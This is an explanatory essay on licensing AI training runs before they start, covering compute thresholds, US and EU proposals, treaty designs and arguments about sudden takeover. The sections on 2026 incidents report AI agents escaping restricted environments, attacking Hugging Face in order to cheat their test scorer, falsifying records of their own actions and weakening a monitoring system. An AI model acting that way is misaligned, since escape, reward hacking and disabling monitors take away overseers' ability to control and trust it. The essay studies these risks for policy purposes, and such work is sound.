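# Licensing large AI training runs before they start, as a defense against sudden AI takeover

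## Training runs, compute and what a license would cover

A training license is official permission that a developer would need before starting an AI training run above a set size. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the internal numbers that largely determine what the model can do. Some people who propose such licenses worry about a sudden takeover, in which an AI system gains control that humans cannot reverse, too quickly for anyone to act on the warnings. They reason that a government can prevent such a system from ever existing by refusing the run, while any later rule applies only once the system exists.

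To judge that reasoning, a reader needs to know how companies build these models and how anyone could know the size of a training run before it starts. A strict definition of "license" also helps, because politicians and journalists use the word for several different things.

### From the first run to release

To build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a developer chooses an architecture, which determines how the parameters connect, and collects and cleans a lot of text and other data. Engineers also test ideas in experimental runs. Each of these is small compared with the main training run that follows, so a license requirement based on the size of a single run would not cover them.

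Pre-training comes next, and is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The model predicts each successive token (usually a word or part of one) in the data, and after every batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. A big run uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the European Union's AI Act, treat the start of this run as the beginning of a model's lifecycle.

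A model fresh from pre-training can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. All of this later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on a narrower set of data, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer may repeat these steps many times with one pre-trained model. Each step changes the parameters and so counts as training, but the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training as further development of the same model, so another round of RL does not create a new one.

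A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a newly trained model. They may have it write software, run experiments or help to train its successor, without releasing it. This internal deployment matters a good deal for takeover because a dangerous system would already be running on the company's computers, with whatever access the staff had given it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals that would make companies evaluate a model before they use it to develop the next one. He is cautious about new regulation but finds this idea more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, which he thinks nobody has defined well enough to enforce. He also asks who would set the criteria, and who would decide that a model was safe enough for the work.

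The developer then releases the model, either through an online service or by publishing its parameters for anyone to download. After that, most of the computing is inference, which means running the trained model. One answer takes very little compute, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. Users also build scaffolding around the model, meaning tools, memory, prompts and cooperating copies that let it do more without retraining. A training license does not directly cover any of this.

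A law could apply at any stage of a model's development. It could impose requirements before pre-training, when no model exists yet, or before a large round of post-training, when examiners could test the unfinished model. It could also set conditions on internal deployment or release, or require companies to report accidents after they happen. An earlier check gives examiners less evidence, but a refusal can prevent more harm.

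### How to measure a run

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. Each is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP *per second*. The law-journal article compares training compute to the distance a car has covered, so chip speed corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

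That calculation assumes a chip working flat out, and no chip in a large run does. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, for reasons that Epoch AI sets out in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Epoch AI is a research organization that keeps a public database of AI models. The share of peak speed that a run really achieves is its utilization, which in large runs is typically 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to that database. The estimate of training compute is therefore a product of four numbers:

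training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × running time in seconds

In a worked example from the Commission's guidelines, a developer uses 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train a language model. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 50% utilization the run comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's extra duties apply.

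Training compute can also be estimated without information about the hardware. For the most common design of language model, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six arises because predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters that trains on 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule fails for designs that use only some of their parameters at a time, so for those Epoch AI counts only the active parameters.

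An authority could use both methods, comparing the model size and data that a developer declares with the chip-hours on its computing bill. Outsiders without this information estimate compute much less accurately. Epoch AI gives its estimates a range of a factor of 3 in either direction where the developer has published the details, 10 where some of them are ambiguous, and 31 where the estimate rests mostly on plausible guesses. Its estimate for GPT-4, which it pieced together from secondhand reports, has the widest range. The Commission, by contrast, expects a developer's own estimate to be accurate to within 30%. A rule based on training compute has to start from what the developer declares or from the records of whoever supplied the chips.

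### Why the developer knows the figure in advance

A developer chooses, or can estimate well, every number in these formulas before the run. It reserves the chips and decides how long to keep them. The manufacturer publishes their peak speed, and smaller runs on the same equipment give a fair idea of utilization. The size of the model and the amount of data are part of the design. Developers make a budget before committing thousands of chips for months, and that budget includes the compute they plan to use.

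European law already relies on this. A recital of the AI Act, one of the introductory passages that explain its purpose, says that training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission therefore says they should make the estimate before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate falls below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their actual use. This is sensible because, with the 30% margin, a run declared at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could really be a little over 10²⁵.

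The forecast is less reliable for compute used after pre-training, because a developer can decide halfway through the year to do far more RL on a model than it had planned. Experts also disagree about whether this compute should count. The AI Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

A more serious problem is that the size of a run is an imperfect guide to what the resulting model can do. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as compute grows, but particular abilities emerge less evenly. The law-journal article cites GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come largely from how tests are scored, since a test that gives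 no credit for near misses hides gradual improvement. Either way, before a run starts, a developer knows how much compute it will use but can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as a first filter for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, but not to determine by itself what a developer must do about the risks.

### Four duties, one of them a license

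Once a run is large enough to attract attention, a law can ask for several things, and people often run them together.

The lightest requirement is reporting, in which the developer tells the government that a large run is under way or planned. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, and must give its compute estimate and explain how it arrived at it. The company may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm. If the Commission rejects the argument, the company must meet the extra duties for such models, but it can start training without waiting for an answer and does not have to stop after a rejection. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also required companies to report planned runs above a threshold, until President Trump revoked it.

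Self-assessment requires more of the developer, which must examine the dangers of its own model and address them. The EU also requires this for models above its threshold. California's law, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A company can start its assessment before the run, using forecasts, and improve it as the model develops. But the company is judging its own model and has a financial interest in the result.

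In testing before release, a government laboratory or an independent evaluator examines the finished model. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would make federal review compulsory for the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill tracker Legisletter, in *S. 2938*. Outside testing produces much better evidence than a forecast can, since there is a real model to test. But the developer may have been using the model internally for some time before evaluators examine it, so the test may come too late to prevent a takeover that begins inside the company. Lawmakers can strengthen the requirement by forbidding release until the model passes, but the developer would still not need permission to build it.

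Only a rule that requires the developer to get permission before the run begins is a training license. The developer applies, and an authority grants the application, refuses it or attaches conditions. If officials do nothing, the run does not go ahead, whereas it would under a reporting or self-assessment rule, or a rule about testing before release. The burden of proof also moves to the applicant, who has to show that the run is acceptably safe. Without a license requirement, the government has to show that something is wrong.

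By contrast, a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has sent to members of Congress would impose substantial duties on developers without requiring them to get permission to train. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report incidents, and outside evaluators would review them regularly. The Department of Commerce could block a model only by going to a federal judge in Washington, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

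These duties can be combined, and a license would probably depend on the lighter ones. An authority cannot process applications for runs it does not know about, and an application would consist largely of the developer's assessment of its own risks.

In public debate, "licensing AI" often means something weaker than, or different from, permission to train. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, applies the term to a federal framework for evaluating models before public release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that these evaluations are voluntary but noted doubts about how voluntary they would be. If companies come to feel that they cannot release a model without the government's approval, Conner's term is fair. Even then, the government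 would be approving the model's release rather than its training.

A license can also apply to a company. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies to hold a public charter, modeled on those of national banks, and to have it reapproved every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The charter requirement would give the government considerable power over which companies may operate, but it would not by itself require them to get approval for each large training run.

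The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closer to licensing in the strict sense. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads it as creating a permit system for work on "advanced" AI. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describe it a little differently, as a ban on superintelligent systems and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause itself would not be a licensing system, because developers would have no one to apply to. It would lead to one if, after the pause, the regulator had to approve each large training run before it began.

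## Why a sudden takeover argues for acting before training

Since a decision made before training has to rest on forecasts, anyone who wants it made then has to explain why the government should not wait for a model that it can test. The usual explanation is that an AI takeover could be sudden. In steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A capable AI system may hide its aims until it is strong enough to act on them.
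2. Capability may rise from manageable to dangerous within a single training run.
3. The time between a system becoming dangerous and an irreversible loss of control may be shorter than the time people need to detect the danger, decide what to do and shut the system down.
4. Therefore the last moment at which people can reliably act is before the run.

The argument for acting before training rests on three premises: an AI system could hide its aims, capability could jump suddenly, and a takeover could happen quickly. If any one of these is false, a later safeguard is available. If a system could not hide its aims, a developer could train it, test it and delete it if it failed. If capability grew in small steps, people would meet a slightly dangerous model before they built a very dangerous one. If a takeover took a long time, staff could monitor the system and switch it off when it misbehaved.

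All three premises concern what *may* happen. Supporters think that is enough to justify acting before training, because nobody could undo a loss of control, whereas a government can reverse its refusal of a license the following year. How much the premises justify still depends on how likely they are to all be true. If each had an independent one-in-three chance, the chance of all three would be about 4%. The chances are probably not independent, though, since a more capable system would tend to be better at hiding and quicker to act.

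### The argument that warnings may not come

The best-known version of the idea of hidden aims is the treacherous turn, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose training has left a system with a goal that its developers would not want, and the system understands its situation well enough to see that they will retrain it or shut it down if they discover the goal. Whatever the goal is, the system has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, and it loses that reason once it can resist them. Such a system would do well in safety tests, but so would a system that shared its developers' aims, so the tests could not distinguish the two. Bostrom imagines years in which early systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer, until people see the improving record and relax.

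To do this, the system must have a lasting goal, know that people are watching it and plan well enough to keep up the pretense. Developers can also examine more than outward behavior. OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity and automated investigators that read the available reasoning it wrote before acting, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A model that plans in writing will have difficulty hiding its plans, but nobody knows how long models will keep planning in writing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company tests how reliably monitors can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

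Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the broader case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, so nobody knows exactly what aims training has produced. They also argue that engineers can practice their methods of control only on systems too weak to kill them, and that those methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Engineers usually learn from disasters, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this one would leave nobody to learn from it. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, a much stronger measure than licensing.

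For the possibility of a sudden jump in capability, Yudkowsky has long used a comparison from evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, but only humans have been to the Moon. He infers that a modest change in the machinery can make an enormous difference to what it can do. Bostrom proposes a mechanism, which he writes as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

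Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first humans supply the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement increases optimization power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. In Bostrom's fastest scenario, the system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, while in his slowest this takes decades or centuries.

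### The argument for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an influential reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world. Many companies are looking for anything useful, so a cheap route to great power is unlikely to go unnoticed until a single training run reveals it. Christiano also answers the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so those abilities could appear abruptly in humans. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities and will find partial versions along the way.

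In his gradual takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which is still very fast by ordinary standards. Tom Davidson, who modeled AI progress in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that about three years would pass between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it.

If Christiano is right, people will see powerful and badly behaved systems before they face an overwhelming one. But a license applies to individual runs, and three years may contain only a few generations of large models. If each generation uses ten times as much compute as the last, capability can rise smoothly with compute and still go from manageable to overwhelming in one run. Examiners could guard against this by testing saved versions of the model during training, but only if the model could not yet hide its abilities.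 The premise about jumps therefore depends heavily on the one about hiding.

A gradual takeoff can also end in a sudden takeover. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a world that hands more and more of its affairs to AI systems over many years and then loses control abruptly when many of them fail at once. People in that world would know much more about AI than we do and have much better evidence for writing a law, but they could still run out of time at the end.

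### How long it takes to stop a run

The premise about speed is easier to examine as an inequality. Let D be the time from a system becoming dangerous to an alert, R the time staff take to review the alert and decide, and S the time it takes to carry out a stop. Let L be the time from the same starting point until a stop would no longer restore control. People can rely on reacting only if

D + R + S < L

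and the premise is that L may turn out to be the smaller side.

L can end well before a takeover is complete, because switching off the original model achieves little once a copy is running on computers the developer does not control. A dangerous system might wait a long time before doing anything, but the wait adds equally to D and L unless a test reveals the danger in the meantime. The comparison between D and L therefore depends mostly on what happens after the system's first move.

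OpenAI has published figures for everything on the left. In August 2026 it set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Help Net Security reported that responders should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which blocks further output from a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

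A real incident tested the August targets on September 20, when an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself with software tools) reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. The times in the right-hand column come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

| Step | OpenAI's target or stated maximum | Run of September 20 |
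|---|---|---|
| Alert (D) | 30 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| Review and decision (R) | 30 minutes | a staff member acknowledged the alert after 3 minutes |
| Stop (S) | 35 seconds, since November | the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand |
| Total | about 1 hour | about 2 hours 40 minutes |

Detection went well, but stopping the model was delayed. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the month, also records that the model ran for more than two hours after the automatic stop failed. The delay apparently did little harm because the agent had only been putting questions to a chatbot, but the escape came about a month after OpenAI had announced tighter controls. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it was the first such escape the company had reported since that announcement.

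Control Room seems well suited to this kind of failure. It cuts off the model's output centrally, so it does not depend on each research job to shut itself down, and it refuses all requests if its own service becomes unavailable. But its 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order, and OpenAI has published no independent test results, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. The one-hour total is also a target for when things go well, so anyone applying the inequality to a more dangerous system should use figures for a response that goes badly.

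A much worse case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their restricted environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents regained internet access by July 8, and the company's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion. D was therefore about 11 days. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests.

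OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company believes this would have given its staff time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. By these figures, a response that took about an hour would have come well before the breach. But Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that the replay is the company's own reconstruction, without published independent validation. OpenAI also had the considerable advantage of knowing what sort of behavior to look for.

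Nobody has measured L for a takeover. If it were minutes, as at the fast end of Bostrom's range, OpenAI's best response would be too slow. If it were several days, even the September response would be fast enough. Critics can reasonably add that the developer partly controls L, since stronger isolation makes it longer, and that automation shortens the response time. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. It also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. The speed of the response would then depend on AI systems whose own aims people would have to trust, and the premise about hiding would apply to those systems too.

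### What the 2026 incidents are evidence for

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the July events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. OpenAI also found some agents that refused.

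There is some evidence that models will deceive. METR found agents looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and a few succeeded on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a human, and they wrote openly about doing so in their reasoning. This falls short of patiently concealing a long-term goal from developers. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened a monitoring system during internal coding work and that the company had no satisfying explanation, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

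The incidents do not show that a system has tried to take over, or that one could. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so their restraint in some exchanges proves little. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta also confirmed containment failures in September.

The July evidence mostly counts against the premise about jumps. OpenAI found in retrospect that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Someone watching for those trends could have stopped the run before it finished. The model was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so a licensing authority that looked only at size would have had little reason to treat the two differently.

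OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On Christiano's view, people should expect such incidents, because weaker systems will misbehave clumsily and give everyone time to prepare. Bostrom's argument suggests that people may instead fix the misbehavior of systems that are bad at hiding it and gain confidence, while learning little about systems that hide it well. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, treats the models' willingness to get around restrictions to finish a task as an early form of the classic alignment failure. Christiano's and Bostrom's readings both fit the facts so far. Either way, the danger appeared inside the company, so a test before release would have come too late.

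### Which dangerous moments a gate at the start would cover

The argument for acting "before the run" could apply to more than one training run. Danger could arise at four moments, and a license required only at the start of pre-training would protect against it better at some of them than at others.

Such a license covers pre-training best. A model that is only learning to predict text normally has no tools and no task to carry out, so it has few ways to affect the world during the run. But it gains much of the knowledge and ability that later makes it dangerous. An authority that refuses the run prevents both this learning and every later use of the model.

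The model begins to act during RL, which is also when both the behavior behind the July attack and the September escape arose. If officials approved only the pre-training run, they would have no say over how much RL followed. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company was already improving its models "sometimes without major new training runs". The sudden-takeover argument therefore implies that a large round of RL needs its own approval before it starts, because that may be the last safe moment to stop the resulting system.

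A model's access changes during internal deployment, even if its parameters stay the same. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, it can reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company therefore relies more on the model's own good behavior and less on isolation. A license to train could include conditions on this access, but the decision to allow training would not by itself control it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative takeover story, the trouble begins after the main training is over, when a company runs its new model overnight on hard mathematical problems.

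Recursive self-improvement would be the most sudden route, and licensing covers only part of it. If a licensed model helped design a successor that needed a pre-training run above the threshold, the developer would have to apply again. But the developer would not have to apply for an improvement that needed little compute, or for a better training method that the model discovered through many small experiments. Bostrom's fraction grows fastest when a system makes itself smarter without waiting for anyone. A system that needed a huge new run for each step would have to wait for chips and a license, so licensing works best against the slower kind of self-improvement.

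### If control slips away slowly, or to many systems

If L were ten years rather than ten hours, people could observe the damage, argue about it, change the law and withdraw systems from use. Requiring permission before training would still prevent some harm, but it would no longer be the only reliable measure. Officials would be refusing useful models based on forecasts when they could wait for evidence at much less risk than in a sudden takeover.

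A slow loss of control may also be dangerous. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, as AI systems replace the human work and participation those institutions depend on. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it. In the inequality, D could be very long because there would be no clear event to detect, and R would include elections and legislation. Reacting could fail here too, but a training license would be an odd remedy because no particular run would have caused the problem.

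The number of systems matters as well as the speed. METR thought that agents working together in July reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An authority that judged only one copy of a model would have underestimated the group. But these agents were copies of a few models from one developer. Refusing permission to train those models would have stopped the whole group, so the ability to run many copies of a model does not much weaken the case for a license.

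If a takeover emerged from how hundreds of systems from many developers interacted, each system might have passed a careful review, and some might have been too small to need one. Blocking any single run would then make little difference, because the other systems would still exist. A licensing authority could slow the process by refusing most large runs, but it would have to defend that as a limit on the industry's pace, because it could not claim that each refusal had prevented a system capable of takeover.

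## Proposals for training licenses and where the law stands

Licensing became a serious political proposal in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. Asked where to set the threshold, Altman said that one based on compute would be easiest, though it would have to change as methods improved. He preferred one based on capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her approach, no training run would need a license, because the rules would apply only to how models are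 used.

Two months later Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, from universities, research groups and AI companies, developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that ordinary product rules might fail because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot easily stop people from misusing a released model, and capabilities spread quickly once one company has them. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and some means of enforcement. One way to enforce the standards was to require a license, chiefly for releasing a model and possibly for developing one.

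The senators who had led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. These conditions covered a company's general conduct. The framework set no compute threshold and did not say that officials would approve each training run.

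Congress never passed Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing proposal, and by 2025 they were backing a weaker bill, introduced by Hawley and co-sponsored by Blumenthal. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter, and would require federal testing before release but not before training.

### From reporting a run to asking permission

A government could also introduce licensing in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from the duty American companies had at the time to tell the government about a very large training run before it began. As AI became more dangerous, the government could ask for a risk assessment along with the notice. This might be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear power plants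 already prepare safety cases. Eventually, the run itself could require approval from regulators, who already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Belfield expects licensing to cost companies little, because only a few companies attempt large runs, once or twice a year, and they already plan them carefully and assess the risks. This is convincing for the risk assessment, but waiting for approval could add a cost, since a developer that has reserved thousands of chips may have to pay for them until officials decide. Regulators could reduce that cost by accepting applications months ahead, when the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but has not yet reserved the chips.

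He also suggests that, because advanced chips are scarce, governments could get companies to take part by letting them accumulate large numbers of chips only if they accept oversight. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme assumes progress will keep coming largely from more compute. He thinks the case would be much weaker if progress came from better algorithms instead, or if companies learned to spread a run over many small sites.

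### ControlAI's three licenses

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is a short but complete design for licensing in the strict sense. It would turn the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded into independent national regulators with the power to issue three kinds of license.

Under ControlAI's scheme, a developer would need a license for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. It would have to file detailed plans for reducing the risks and procedures for shutting down systems whose risks became unacceptable. The plans would have to match the promises that leading companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies promised to define a level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below that level. A regulator could hold a company to this promise before the run.

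The shutdown procedures, however, do not resolve the risk of sudden takeover, since even a well-prepared shutdown may come too late. An applicant with an excellent shutdown plan could meet this requirement while proposing to train the kind of system that the license exists to prevent. To address this, ControlAI relies on a separate rule that nobody could develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which it describes as a robust argument for why the AI will not use the capabilities of concern. The main difficulty is writing such an argument about a model that does not exist yet.

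Under ControlAI's proposal, cloud providers and data centers operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. About 100 Nvidia H100s would be enough to require a license. At 40% utilization, those chips would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for a training license. Finishing in 90 days would take more than 3,000. The regulator would therefore oversee many facilities too small to complete a licensable run alone in a reasonable time, which would make it harder for a developer to split a large run among several small data centers unnoticed.

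The application license is for developers who build on a model that already has a training license. It is meant to keep their changes within the safety rules, and approval would be automatic if the changes did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. Using the automatic route requires predicting whether a change will make the model more capable, which is a smaller version of the forecasting problem that a license before pre-training faces. ControlAI leaves open whether the original developer would need new approval for a large round of RL on its own model.

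ControlAI would ban four kinds of AI, even below the thresholds: AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI without a safety case, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. A regulator could withdraw the licenses of a company that broke these rules, delete its systems and have it prosecuted. A board, advised by scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. The ban on AI that improves AI is the hardest to apply, because programmers already use models to write the software that trains new ones. Lorica's objection that nobody has defined self-improving AI well enough to enforce a ban applies here too.

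### Bans and licenses in the treaty proposals

If only one country required licenses, a developer could train elsewhere, so several authors have designed international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify compute thresholds. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, and his colleagues wrote *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote *Keep the Future Human*. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent what they call the premature creation of superintelligence. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues described a "pause button" for AI that works by controlling computing hardware.

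Most of these proposals set two thresholds for training runs. They would forbid runs above the higher one and allow runs between the two only under a license or monitoring. Two authors would also ban data centers above a certain computing speed.

| Proposal | Runs banned above | Runs licensed or monitored above | Data centers banned above | Data centers licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
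| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (license) | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (license) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (license) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (license) |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP of post-training | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | none given | 16 H100 chips (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |

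The compute levels at which the proposed bans start differ by a factor of a thousand. GPT-4, which Belfield puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have needed a license under Miotti's or Aguirre's rules, which would let companies keep training models of roughly that size under supervision. Scher's and Al Ramiah's rules would have forbidden it. Scher and his colleagues want to stop development well below GPT-4's size, and their treaty would ban even a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would not need a training license under ControlAI's scheme.

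Scher's treaty also sets a very low threshold for monitoring. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴, so inspectors would watch clusters long before any of them could break the ban alone.

Koopmanschap and Barten also recorded that Miotti's, Aguirre's and Scher's proposals would have an authority approve training in advance, while Al Ramiah's would not. Its designers also use the word "licensing", but for a system in which the chips' built-in software allows them to operate only with authorization. Such a license controls the hardware rather than permitting a particular training run.

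Under a system with both a license and a ban, officials can approve or refuse only runs between the two compute thresholds. For Miotti and Aguirre, that range spans a factor of 100, or two generations of models if each used ten times as much compute as the last. Belfield thought in 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030. On a steady path from GPT-4 to that figure, the largest runs would pass the ban threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 2026. The ban would then restrict the biggest developers more than the license would.

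### The Sanders–Casar bill

The most ambitious proposal before the U.S. Congress also combines a ban with federal approval. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill defines superintelligence as a system that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity.

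This permanent ban depends entirely on what a system can do. An "advanced" system, by contrast, is generally defined as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not already released.

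Critics say the ban's wording may already cover existing models. The one-page summary from Sanders and Casar is broader than the House definition. It covers systems that match *or* exceed human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, and those that someone could easily modify to do so. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, which favors business-friendly rules, told reporters that some executives might say they had already crossed the line, which would make the bill a ban on AI in practice. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a Turkish report on the bill, quotes ControlAI praising the test of whether an AI could overpower the federal government. ControlAI likes this test because lawmakers do not have to describe in advance how such an AI would work.

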